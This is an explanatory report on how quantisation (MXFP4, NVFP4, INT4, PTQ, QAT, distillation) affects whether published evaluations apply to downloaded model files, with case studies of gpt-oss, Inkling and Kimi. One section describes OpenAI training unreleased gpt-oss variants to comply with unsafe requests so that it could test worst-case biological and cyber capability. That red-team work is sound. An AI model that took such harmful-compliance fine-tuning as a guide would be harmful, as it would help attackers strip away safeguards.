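# Quantised AI models: how far the developer's own checkpoint and third-party copies match the model that was evaluated

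## Quantised checkpoints and the ways they are made

A large language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). A checkpoint is a saved set of weights that a program can load and run. Most developers train in bf16, a number format that uses 16 bits for each weight. In this format, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights, takes up 1,121 GB. Quantisation shrinks the file by rounding the weights to a small set of values that need only 8 bits, 4 bits or fewer. NVIDIA, the chip maker that developed Nemotron, reduced the file to 352.3 GB by quantising most of the weights to 4 bits. Quantisation sometimes also rounds the activations, the intermediate results that the model computes as it runs.

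Developers publish test results for a model, such as its scores in mathematics and coding or the rate at which it refuses dangerous requests. A user may then download and run a quantised file a third of the size. The published results may not apply to that file, and the user cannot tell from the model's name, because both files usually have the same one.

Relying on the developer's test results could be justified in two ways. The user's file may be the same file that the developer tested, or someone may have compared the two files and shown that they behave alike. OpenAI's gpt-oss meets the first condition because OpenAI evaluated and released it in the same 4-bit format, while Google's quantised checkpoints of its Gemma models depend on a comparison. A comparison shows how similar two files are only in the behaviour it covers. For example, a copy that matches the original in arithmetic could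 still answer requests that the original refuses.

Confirming that a checkpoint is the same model that was evaluated takes some care. A test result depends on the exact weights, the number format and the conditions under which the model ran, which together make up the evaluated artefact. NVIDIA's 4-bit Nemotron file, for example, runs on two generations of the company's chips. The newer generation, Blackwell, computes with 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations. The older one, Hopper, has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so the serving software uses 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. The computation therefore differs slightly between the two chips, and a score measured on one is, strictly speaking, only evidence of how a similar model performs when applied to the other.

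### Rounding a block of weights

MXFP4 and NVFP4, two widely used formats, store each weight in four bits. One bit holds the sign and the other three select one of eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Many weights are so small that they would round to zero, so the file also stores scales, which are multipliers that each apply to a block of neighbouring weights.

MXFP4 is an industry standard that Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023) defined in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* for a consortium of AMD, Arm, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. Each block of 32 weights shares a scale, which is always a power of two. The specification's basic conversion rule sets the scale by taking the largest power of two that does not exceed the block's largest magnitude and dividing it by 4, the largest power of two on the 4-bit grid. It then divides each weight by the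 scale, rounds the result to the nearest value on the grid, and reduces any magnitude above 6 to 6.

Suppose a block of 32 weights includes 0.11, −0.42, 0.07 and 0.90, and 0.90 is the largest. The largest power of two below 0.90 is 0.5, and dividing that by 4 gives a scale of 0.125.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.125 | Value on the 4-bit grid | Weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.125 |
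| −0.42 | −3.36 | −3 | −0.375 |
| 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.90 | 7.2 | 6 (the limit) | 0.75 |

The largest weight changes the most. Representing it exactly would take a value of 7.2, but the grid stops at 6, so the weight loses a sixth of its size.

The specification also permits other conversion rules. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) cites a finding by Mishra and colleagues that rounding the scale up, so that no weight hits the limit, helps. Under that rule the scale in the example becomes 0.25, and the four weights become 0.125, −0.375, 0.125 and 1.0. This avoids clamping, but 0.90 is now 0.10 too high and 0.07 nearly doubles. Two people can therefore follow the standard when converting the same model to MXFP4 and produce different files.

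The storage cost follows from the layout. A block of 32 weights takes 32 × 4 = 128 bits, plus 8 bits for the scale, which makes 136 bits, or 4.25 per weight. NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, has blocks of 16. Each takes 16 × 4 + 8 = 72 bits, or 4.5 per weight. (NVFP4 adds one 32-bit scale for each tensor, meaning each whole array of weights, but that cost is negligible when spread over millions of them.)

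The extra quarter of a bit gives NVFP4 a better-fitting scale, because fewer weights share each one and its 8-bit block scales need not be powers of two. The ideal scale for mapping 0.90 onto 6 is 0.15. The nearest scale NVFP4 can store, leaving the tensor-level scale aside, is 0.15625, which brings 0.90 back as about 0.94. In *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4*, Chhugani, Jeong and colleagues (2026) accept that MXFP4 is less accurate and propose two ways of choosing scales in software that narrow the gap on existing hardware. NVIDIA, which has an obvious interest in the comparison, reports that in a training run with an 8-billion-weight model and a trillion tokens, it needed roughly 36% more tokens with MXFP4 to reach the same final loss. INT4, another common 4-bit format, also has a scale for each group of weights but uses evenly spaced integers instead of the uneven grid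 of NVFP4 and MXFP4.

A checkpoint labelled with one format seldom uses that format throughout. Nemotron 3 Ultra, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many parallel sub-networks (experts) and runs only a few of them for any given token. Its quantised checkpoint stores only the routed experts in NVFP4. The attention layers stay in bf16 and several other parts are in 8 bits, so the checkpoint averages a little over 5 bits per weight.

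### Rounding a finished model

The quickest way to make a quantised checkpoint is post-training quantisation (PTQ), which rounds the weights of a finished model without further training. Usually, a small sample of text is first run through the model to see what values occur, and the scales are set to suit them. This step is called calibration. PTQ doesn't require the original training data or code, so outsiders as well as the developer can do it.

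Most of the skill in quantising a model is in choosing the scales. The simplest method sets each block's scale from its largest value, so a single outlier can distort the rest of the block. If the 0.90 in the example were 6.0, the basic MXFP4 rule would give a scale of 1; both 0.11 and 0.07 would then round to zero, and −0.42 would become −0.5. Other methods search for the scale that minimises the average squared error. *Four Over Six* (Cook, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a third method, for NVFP4, to deal with the wide gap between 4 and 6 on the grid. It tries mapping each block's largest value to 6 and to 4, and keeps the better result. In NVIDIA's example of a block containing 10, 20, 30 and 40, mapping 40 to 6 puts 30 near 4.6, which rounds down to 4, an error of 13%, whereas mapping 40 to 4 represents all four values exactly.

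GPTQ and AWQ are two popular PTQ methods that use the sample text to decide how to round. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer, and to compensate for the error from rounding some weights, it adjusts those it has not yet rounded. AWQ uses the activations to find the weights that matter most for a layer's output, and rescales them before rounding to reduce the error in them. With both methods the result depends partly on the sample, so a copy calibrated on English prose may differ from one calibrated on code.

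A smaller error in the weights does not guarantee more faithful behaviour, so any claim that a quantised model matches the original has to rest on measurements of its behaviour. In NVIDIA's experiments on Nemotron 3 Ultra, choosing scales to minimise squared error made the error in the weights 27.1% lower than with the four-over-six method, but benchmark scores did not consistently improve.

GGUF is a file format, though it is often mentioned alongside GPTQ and AWQ, which are quantisation methods. Programs that read it, mainly llama.cpp, run models on ordinary computers. A typical GGUF repository offers the same model at several precisions under labels such as Q8_0 (a little over 8 bits per weight) and Q4_K_M (a little under 5). The label indicates the rounding scheme, but not who made the build, which source file they used, or whether anyone compared the result with the original.

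The Inkling models of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, show how quickly copies multiply under one name. *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*, a post by Hugging Face, the site where most open models are available for download, pointed users to the developer's 16-bit checkpoint, a separate NVFP4 checkpoint from the same developer, and builds for llama.cpp. Third parties added their own copies. *Inkling Small MXFP4*, a model page on Hugging Face, offers a version of the smaller Inkling cut from 532 GB to 163 GB by rounding nearly all the experts to MXFP4 and leaving the rest in bf16. *Inkling NVFP4 mlx*, another page, offers a version made by expanding the developer's NVFP4 file and rounding it again into a different 4-bit format for Apple computers. The page warns of some extra loss of quality and says that nobody has yet checked the outputs of its rewritten model code against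 the original.

The accuracy lost to PTQ varies with the model. Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, a report from NVIDIA, find that 8-bit rounding works well for most language models and 4-bit rounding for very large ones, while small models and sensitive tasks often suffer. They also note that many of the more sophisticated PTQ algorithms help little with NVFP4, because its small blocks already limit most of the damage from outliers.

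### Training with the rounding in place

When PTQ loses too much accuracy, the alternative is quantisation-aware training (QAT), in which the model adapts to the rounding as it trains. The software keeps high-precision versions of all the weights, called the master weights. In the forward pass, when the model computes its predictions, the software rounds these weights and uses the rounded values, which simulates the finished 4-bit file. In the backward pass, it computes the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight to reduce the error.

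A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the true gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, and the model would learn nothing from it. QAT therefore ignores the rounding step in the backward pass and sends the gradient straight through to the master weights.

The master weights need their extra precision because small training updates would otherwise be lost to rounding. At a scale of 0.125, the weight of −0.42 from the example rounds to −0.375. If an update moves it by −0.01 to −0.43, the rounded value does not change. Another update of the same size takes it to −0.44, past the halfway point of −0.4375, and the rounded value becomes −0.5. When training ends, the developer rounds the master weights one last time and exports the result.

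In the LMSYS tutorial *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), NVIDIA engineers fine-tuned the smaller gpt-oss model in bf16 so that it would stop refusing harmless requests. Its pass rate on a test set of such requests rose from 30% to 98%. PTQ back to MXFP4 lowered the rate to 59%, undoing more than half of the gain, while QAT kept it at 97%. On a second task, reasoning in languages other than English, PTQ lowered the score by only ten points. These results cover one model and two test sets, but they suggest that rounding can damage one newly trained behaviour much more than another.

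A good score after QAT does not make the copy a faithful one, however. QAT trains on the same kind of objective as ordinary training, typically predicting the next token in a set of texts. Nothing in that objective rewards the copy for resembling the original. Quantisation-aware distillation (QAD) changes the objective. The original model serves as a teacher, and the quantised copy, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The loss that training drives down is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the two:

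KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Here P(y) is the probability the teacher gives to token y, Q(y) is the student's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the student gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the divergence is about 0.027.

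Xin and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama Nemotron Super V1, a model of 49 billion weights. They trained both copies on about 0.3 billion tokens and tested them on 5,000 texts that neither had seen. On the standard loss for predicting those texts, the bf16 original and the QAT copy both scored 0.408, and the QAD copy scored a slightly worse 0.416. Although the QAT copy matched the original's loss, its KL divergence from the original was 0.311, compared with 0.004 for the QAD copy. QAT had produced a different model that was equally good at the task, and Xin and colleagues liken QAT to an extra stage of post-training.

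The gap can also appear in the scores themselves, particularly for models that gained their skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training rewards the good ones. AceReason Nemotron, a 7-billion-weight model of this kind, scored 63.5 in bf16 on a set of 2025 competition mathematics problems. It scored 58.7 after PTQ, 46.1 after QAT and 62.0 after QAD. The QAT run used data from an earlier, supervised stage and apparently overwrote part of what reinforcement learning had added. Xin and colleagues evaluated ten saved versions from each training run and kept the one with the best average on the benchmarks, which gave QAT and QAD an advantage over PTQ. Because both had this advantage, it cannot explain the difference between their scores.

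The order of training and testing therefore matters more to readers of an evaluation than the label "QAT". The results apply to the file that people download if the developer tested the rounded model after QAT. If QAT came after the tests, the download is a further-trained model that needs its own tests.

### Training in 4 bits throughout

QAT saves no computation during training, because the rounding is only simulated. Recent chips can do 4-bit arithmetic directly, and developers have begun to use it for training itself. The resulting model is not necessarily a 4-bit model, or one that was evaluated in 4 bits. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, NVIDIA used 4-bit training for speed. Its 12-billion-weight model, trained on 10 trillion tokens, scored almost the same as a model trained in 8 bits (62.58% against 62.62% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning). About 16%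 of the linear layers stayed in bf16, the master weights were in 32 bits, and NVIDIA ran all the evaluations in bf16. It also recommends switching to a higher precision for the last phase of training where the lowest possible loss is critical. A 4-bit file made from such a model would be another PTQ copy.

Thinking Machines Lab went further with Inkling 2 Small, a mixture-of-experts model with 594 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active for any one token (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). The company's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* (November 2026) describes the method. The expert layers compute the forward pass in NVFP4 from the first step of pretraining to the last round of reinforcement learning. The backward pass uses MXFP8, an 8-bit relative of MXFP4, because gradients are sensitive to errors that are biased in one direction. Random errors largely average out over the many tokens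 in a batch, but biased errors build up from step to step.

To prevent this bias, the developers use stochastic rounding in the backward pass. If the available values are 3 and 4, ordinary rounding always turns 3.2 into 3. Stochastic rounding turns it into 3 with 80% probability and into 4 with 20% probability, so the average is still 3.2. The company reports time savings of 8% in pretraining and 20% in reinforcement learning for its largest jobs, compared with training wholly in MXFP8.

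These gains in speed are modest. It matters more for evaluation that the quantised checkpoint needs no calibration, because the model has computed with the same rounding all along. The first Inkling had a 16-bit version and a 4-bit version, so a user of one had to ask how well it matched the other. Here the developer has no such conversion to make. The smaller Inkling 2 Mini was also released with its expert weights in NVFP4 and MXFP8, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026). The developer still has to state which file and which software produced each published score. Anyone who converts the developer's file to GGUF or INT4 rounds the weights again, so the converted copy is no longer identical to the original.

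### Measuring how alike two checkpoints are

When two checkpoints are not identical, how closely they match depends on the measure used. The most common measure is the difference between their scores on the same benchmark. Differences in other rates, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, can be measured the same way, and the general term for any such difference is shift. A shift compares only the totals, while churn is the share of individual prompts whose result differs between the two checkpoints, in either direction.

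The change in a model's score can be much smaller than its churn, the share of answers that switch between right and wrong. If the original gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, and quantisation makes 65 of those answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right, the score falls from 70.0% to 69.5%. Most people would put that down to noise, but 125 answers have switched, a churn of 12.5%. If the test counted refusals instead of right answers, the same figures would mean that the copy answers 65 requests the original refused, even though the refusal rate fell by only half a point.

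In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models quantised under six schemes with the 16-bit originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or the reverse, changes they call flips. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights produced a negligible number of flips. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, between 12% and 30% of answers flipped under two of the schemes. Flips exclude cases in which one wrong answer replaces another. Including those would raise the multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40%.

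Gains and losses nearly cancel, according to Dutta and colleagues, because the model's wrong answers tend to be closer calls than its right ones. A multiple-choice question usually has one right option and three wrong ones, so one would otherwise expect random noise to do much more harm than good. Rounding adds a little noise to the probabilities, which is enough to swap the model's top two options only if they were already close. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the average margin between the top two was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of its right answers changed, against 13.2% of its wrong ones. A little over a third of the changed wrong answers can be expected to become right. Proskurina and colleagues similarly found, according to the review in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), that 4-bit GPTQ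 reduces a model's confidence most on examples where its confidence was already low.

KL divergence compares the models' probabilities, not just their answers, so it can detect changes that no benchmark question happens to reveal. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) includes a proof of this for the related Jensen–Shannon divergence: grouping tokens into a few answers can hide a difference between two models but can never create one. However, a larger KL divergence does not necessarily mean more changed answers. Suppose the original gives two options probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the copy gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The answer flips, but the divergence is only 0.0008. In the earlier example, the divergence was more than thirty times as large, and the top choice stayed the same.

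The relation between KL and flips is tighter when averaged over many prompts. Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between the two on MMLU, across copies with very mild to severe quantisation. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) fits the relation between flips and several measures of divergence. The simplest result is that the flip rate roughly equals total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The flip rate also grows as a power of KL.

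*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) separates how many answers change from whether the changes are improvements. If V of N answers change between right and wrong, and a fraction f of those changes are gains, the score moves by V(2f − 1)/N. In the example, V is 125 and f is 60/125, or 0.48, which gives the half-point loss. KL gives useful information about V but little about f. The paper finds that the apparent link between low KL and high quality disappears among copies that are all very close to the original. A user choosing between two good builds therefore learns little about their quality by comparing their KL.

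Very small divergences are also easy to compute wrongly. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested the standard function for computing divergence in PyTorch, the software library most researchers use. For two 8-bit copies of a small model, both nearly identical to the original, the function understated the average divergence by 19.0% and 4.4%. It also returned negative values, which are mathematically impossible, for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. Churn can also be misinterpreted, because most chatbots pick their words partly at random, so the same checkpoint can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. Unless researchers first measure the churn between repeated runs of the original, they will count changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the rounding.

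## OpenAI's gpt-oss: evaluated and released in the same 4-bit format

Users of gpt-oss don't need such comparisons if they run the file that OpenAI published. In August 2025 the company released two open-weight mixture-of-experts models, whose weights anyone can download: gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion weights, and gpt-oss-20b, with 21 billion. OpenAI prepared both to run with their expert weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, and tested and published them that way. It released no 16-bit version, so the 4-bit file is itself the reference.

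### What OpenAI rounded, and when

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers quantisation in one short paragraph. OpenAI rounded the expert weights during post-training, the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into one that reasons and answers questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), this stage consisted of supervised fine-tuning on examples, then a large amount of reinforcement learning. The model card's description fits quantisation-aware training, but OpenAI does not explain whether the rounding was in place throughout post-training or only for part of it. The company trained on NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper chip without circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so OpenAI must have expanded the rounded weights to a wider format before multiplying.

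The experts hold 98% of the larger model's weights and 91% of the smaller one's. The other weights stay at higher precision. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, these are in the attention layers, the router (which picks the experts for each token), the embeddings (which turn tokens into numbers) and the output layer. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, say these weights are in bf16, a 16-bit format. The file sizes are consistent with this. At 4.25 bits for each expert weight and 16 bits for every other weight, the two files should take up about 65.2 GB and 13.8 GB. OpenAI lists them at 60.8 and 12.8 GiB, which is 65.3 and 13.7 GB.

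OpenAI first described the training more broadly. The original README, the introductory page that accompanies the files, had the phrase "trained with native MXFP4 precision", which readers could take to mean that all of the training ran in 4 bits, as it did for the experts of Inkling 2 Small. The phrase still appears in OpenAI's repository for the smaller model, in xaibie's *gpt*, a user's proposal to restore the older README. In the current README, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, the company instead writes that it post-trained the models with MXFP4 quantisation, and adds: "All evals were performed with the same MXFP4 quantization." Cherrytest's *Update README.md* (2025), a record of the same edit on a Chinese mirror, is dated 13 August 2025, so OpenAI had probably made the correction within eight days of the release.

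The added sentence matters more to users than the corrected one, because a model could be post-trained in 4 bits and still get its published scores from a 16-bit version, as happened with the 12-billion-weight model that NVIDIA pretrained in NVFP4. OpenAI says this did not happen with gpt-oss. Readers have to take the company's word for it, since neither the README nor the model card identifies the tested file by a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file does). But OpenAI would have had little reason to test a version that it was not going to release.

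### The results that apply to the download

OpenAI makes no exceptions to its statement about the evaluations. Taken literally, it covers all the results in the model card for the two models as released. These include tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and tool use, as well as HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations about health. They also include tests of refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), made-up facts and social bias. A selection gives an idea of the range:

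| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions, without tools | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics, without tools | 92.5% | 91.7% |
| HealthBench | 57.6% | 42.5% |
| HealthBench Hard, its most difficult conversations | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| Safe answers to simple requests for non-violent illicit advice | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Safe answers on the same subject in longer, realistic conversations | 69.2% | 65.6% |
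| Safe answers to jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| Resistance to users who try to override the system message | 78.0% | 63.9% |

The low scores apply to the downloaded model as much as the high scores do. Someone who runs OpenAI's file unaltered gets a model that gave unsafe answers in about three in ten of the harder conversations about non-violent illicit activity. The matching format removes only one reason to doubt that these figures apply to the download.

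OpenAI released no 16-bit version of gpt-oss, so outsiders cannot measure how much the rounding lowered its performance. This matters to researchers who study quantisation, but not to someone deciding whether to use the model, because the published scores already reflect the rounding.

### The tests for biological and cyber risk

It is less clear how far the statement applies to OpenAI's tests of the worst an attacker could do with the model. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so OpenAI made, but did not release, its own dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b. It first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one version on web browsing and expert data relevant to biological risk, and another on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI concluded that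 neither version reached "High" capability, the threshold in its safety framework for serious risk.

OpenAI does not state in the model card what number format these versions used. It may have kept the rounding in place during the extra training, or it may have trained and tested them in 16 bits. The README's "all evals" could include them, but it does not settle their format, because their weights differ from those of the download.

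Whether OpenAI tested 4-bit or 16-bit versions matters because this kind of test must not underestimate the model. An attacker with enough hardware can run the fine-tuned model in bf16 instead of returning it to 4 bits. If OpenAI tested versions rounded to 4 bits, and the rounding undid some of the harmful training, an attacker's version could be more capable than the one tested. If it tested 16-bit versions, the results would be a fair upper limit for 4-bit ones too.

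A small loss from rounding would hardly change the results that were far from the threshold. In OpenAI's simulated computer networks, for instance, no model completed any of the attack scenarios, even with hints. A loss of a few points could matter more for the biological results, which were closer to the threshold. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, all the tested models scored above 63%, the level of a strong individual expert, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

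### Same weights under other conditions

Even an unaltered checkpoint can perform very differently from OpenAI's headline scores, which come from the high reasoning setting. Users can set gpt-oss to low, medium or high, which changes how much reasoning text the model generates before answering. On AIME 2025 without tools, the larger model scores 92.5% at high, 80.0% at medium and 50.4% at low. Its HealthBench score varies much less, from 57.6% at high to 53.0% at low. OpenAI does not state the reasoning level used in the refusal tests, so a user who chooses the low setting cannot tell whether those results apply.

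The model's performance also depends on how the software formats the conversation. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the harmony format, which marks who wrote each message and separates the model's reasoning from its final answer. OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without it. Most programs produce this format from a chat template, a small file that comes with the weights.

The file list of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* repository about two months after the release still had the original weight files, but the chat template had changed. The settings that tell the software when to stop generating had also changed, and now included the marker the model uses to request a tool. Two people who downloaded the model a few weeks apart could therefore have identical weights and get different behaviour, particularly when the model uses tools. OpenAI does not specify which software it used for its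 own tests.

### Fine-tuning and rounding again

Many organisations fine-tune an open model on their own data before using it. For gpt-oss this usually means leaving the 4-bit format, because the small updates that training makes would be lost on such a coarse grid. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* sets out a procedure for returning to it:

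1. Convert the MXFP4 weights to bf16 (or another 16-bit format).
2. Fine-tune the model on the new data in the ordinary way, without rounding.
3. Insert the simulated rounding into the forward pass.
4. Continue the fine-tuning with the rounding in place and a small learning rate, such as 0.00001, so that each update changes the weights only slightly.
5. Round the weights one last time and export them as an MXFP4 checkpoint.

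The LMSYS tutorial follows the same plan, except that the second step is optional. NVIDIA advises against skipping that step because it found that going straight to training with simulated rounding gave lower accuracy. Leaving out the fourth step gives PTQ instead.

Converting to bf16 does not lose information by itself. Each expert weight in OpenAI's file is a value on the 4-bit grid multiplied by a power of two, and bf16 can represent these products exactly, leaving aside extreme scales. For example, a weight stored as −3 with a scale of 0.125 becomes −0.375. If nobody changes the weights, the basic MXFP4 rule will convert them back to the same numbers. A bf16 copy of gpt-oss therefore takes up about 234 GB but contains no more information than OpenAI's 65 GB file.

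All the expert weights in gpt-oss start exactly on values that the 4-bit format can represent. Fine-tuning moves them off these values, and post-training quantisation (PTQ) then rounds many of them back. If fine-tuning moves a weight from −0.375 to −0.42, for example, PTQ returns it to −0.375 and the change is lost. The same happens to any small change unless the scale of the weight's block also changes. PTQ therefore tends to make a fine-tuned gpt-oss more like OpenAI's original.

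This is probably why PTQ undid so much of the fine-tuning on harmless requests in the LMSYS experiment. On the other task, non-English reasoning, the original model passed 16% of the tests, the fine-tuned bf16 model 99%, the PTQ copy 89% and the QAT copy 100%.

NVIDIA reports 98% on both tasks for its version of the procedure, compared with 100% and 97% in the LMSYS tutorial. Neither post gives the number of test prompts or any repeated runs, so differences of a point or two are unimportant. The gap on harmless requests between PTQ's 59% and QAT's 97% is far too large to dismiss for that reason, but the figures come from a company that makes the software for QAT. NVIDIA also tried NVFP4 as the final format and found the loss on held-out data 2–3% lower than with MXFP4. That is a reason to use NVFP4, but the resulting file differs even more from the one OpenAI tested.

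Success on the new task does not show what else the training changed. In the tutorial's example, the original model refused a harmless request for five ways to make fire, and the fine-tuned model answered it. Neither post includes results for dangerous requests, so they do not show whether the new model still refuses those. OpenAI's refusal scores no longer apply to the new model, even though it has the same architecture and 4-bit format as the original.

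Conversely, a company might fine-tune gpt-oss to refuse more requests, test the bf16 model, and then round it with a ready-made tool. Nebius, a cloud company, provides a script that converts a bf16 gpt-oss checkpoint to MXFP4 while keeping the router, embeddings and some other parts at full precision. The result is an ordinary PTQ copy, and the rounding could remove some of the added refusals, so the company would need to repeat its tests on the exported file.

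### Copies that keep OpenAI's values and copies that change them

Third parties also convert gpt-oss without fine-tuning it, often to suit particular hardware. Many of these conversions don't need to change the weights. FuriosaAI's *GPT-OSS* describes builds for the company's chips that use OpenAI's MXFP4 format for the experts and higher precision for the attention layers, router and embeddings. AWS's *GPT-OSS Model Recipe*, updated in July 2026, runs the models in MXFP4 on Amazon's Trainium3 chips and in bf16 on the older Trainium2. The bf16 version can hold exactly the same values as the MXFP4 version, but the two chips may add up results in a different order and so occasionally produce different text.

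Anyone with both files can check whether a conversion kept the values by expanding the weights in each to bf16 and comparing them number by number. If all the values are equal, OpenAI tested the same weights, and only the running conditions may differ. This check is much stronger than a benchmark and takes less compute.

Most conversions to another 4-bit format change the weights, because the new grid has different values. INT4, for example, uses evenly spaced integers. If the largest magnitude in a block is 6 and the software maps it to 7, then 0.5 and 1 both round to 1, and 1.5 and 2 both round to 2, so weights that differ in OpenAI's file become identical. NVFP4 has the same grid as MXFP4 and could usually hold the old values exactly if the software kept the old scales, but software normally chooses new ones. If the largest magnitude in a block is 4 and the software maps it to 6, a 3 in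 the same block becomes 4.5, rounds down to 4, and comes back as about 2.7.

Other copies keep the experts unchanged and round the remaining parts. GGUF files can hold MXFP4 weights, so two builds may have identical experts while one stores the attention layers and embeddings in 8 bits and the other in 16. In the larger model, using 8 bits saves only about 2 GB out of 65, but the rounded parts make up a larger share of the weights used for each token than of the file. Each token passes through only 4 of the 128 experts in a layer, but through all of the attention layers and the output layer, which together make up about 30% of the weights that the model uses for that token. OpenAI kept these parts at higher precision throughout post-training, so unlike the experts, they were not trained to work with rounded weights.

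Publishers of copies often reuse OpenAI's scores. For example, the page for NVIDIA's packaged gpt-oss in its software catalogue lists safety results that match OpenAI's to the third decimal. Reusing scores is reasonable for a package with unchanged weights, as long as readers understand that the scores come from OpenAI's tests and not from tests of the packaged software. It is not justified in the same way if the publisher has rounded the weights again.

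When publishers do run their own tests, the settings can affect the results as much as the rounding does. Results are suspect if a copy does much worse than the original on one benchmark and much better on another, because rounding is unlikely to cause a large improvement. The settings alone can move scores in opposite directions. When OpenAI raised the reasoning level of gpt-oss-20b from medium to high without changing the weights, the model's score on AIME 2025 without tools rose from 72.1% to 91.7%, while its score on a test of airline customer service fell from 42.6% to 38.0%.

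A limit on answer length could have an even larger effect. The smaller model writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning for an average AIME problem, so a test that cuts it off early will count many unfinished answers as wrong. To isolate the effect of a conversion, a publisher has to run OpenAI's file and the copy with the same software, template, reasoning level and length limit, and repeat both runs often enough to see how much the scores vary by chance.

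## Kimi and DeepSeek-V4: 4-bit weights during post-training, and conversions made by others

Two Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, have also post-trained models in 4 bits and released them that way. Their models are far larger than gpt-oss. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) has a trillion weights and its Kimi K3 (July 2026) has 2.8 trillion, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) has 1.6 trillion. The two companies are less consistent than OpenAI in stating which number format they tested. Chip makers and cloud companies have converted these models to other 4-bit formats, so some users run weights that have been rounded twice.

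### Kimi K2 Thinking: trained and tested in INT4

K2 Thinking is a mixture-of-experts model with 384 experts per layer, 8 of which process each token. According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company used QAT during post-training, rounding the weights of the mixture-of-experts layers to INT4 but not rounding the activations. The company reports that this roughly doubles the model's text generation speed.

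Moonshot chose QAT because quantisation often makes reasoning models much worse, since they write very long answers. If rounding caused a serious mistake once in every 100,000 tokens on average, a 500-token answer would have a 0.5% chance of containing one. In Moonshot's tests, K2 Thinking could use up to 96,000 tokens of reasoning on a competition mathematics problem, which would raise the chance to 62%. The real damage is probably smaller, because a reasoning model can notice and correct some of its mistakes, but a test with short answers would still miss most of it.

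Having many experts also makes calibration harder for PTQ methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, because the sample text only provides information about the experts that process it. One of NVIDIA's recipes for DeepSeek-V4 uses 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 tokens. With a sample of that size, the average expert in K2 Thinking would process about 680 tokens, and an expert that mostly handles a rare language might process none. QAT reduces this problem because post-training covers far more text, though rarely used experts still get less training than the others.

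Moonshot AI states that all its benchmark results for K2 Thinking are for INT4, so they apply to the download, as OpenAI's results for gpt-oss do. However, the K2 Thinking model card has no tests of refusals or jailbreaks, so the matching format doesn't help someone who wants to know which dangerous requests the model refuses.

Scores also depend on how the model is run. K2 Thinking scored 94.5% on AIME 2025 by itself, 99.1% when it could run Python code, and 100% in a mode that makes eight attempts and combines them. Moonshot warns that the chat mode on its website uses fewer tools and may not reproduce the published scores.

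The card explains how to unpack the INT4 weights into bf16 for software that needs it. As with gpt-oss, unpacking does not restore the precision lost to rounding.

### Kimi K3: MXFP4 from supervised fine-tuning onward

For K3, Moonshot AI switched from INT4 to MXFP4 and rounded the activations to MXFP8, an 8-bit format. The company says in its launch post, *Kimi K3*, that it chose these formats for broad hardware compatibility and began QAT at supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training.

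For Kimi K3, Moonshot did not repeat its earlier statement about the numerical precision used in its tests. The launch post and the model card, which Dell's *Kimi K3* page reproduces, list the reasoning effort, sampling settings and agent software, but not the number format. Moonshot probably tested the MXFP4 version, since it had used that format throughout post-training.

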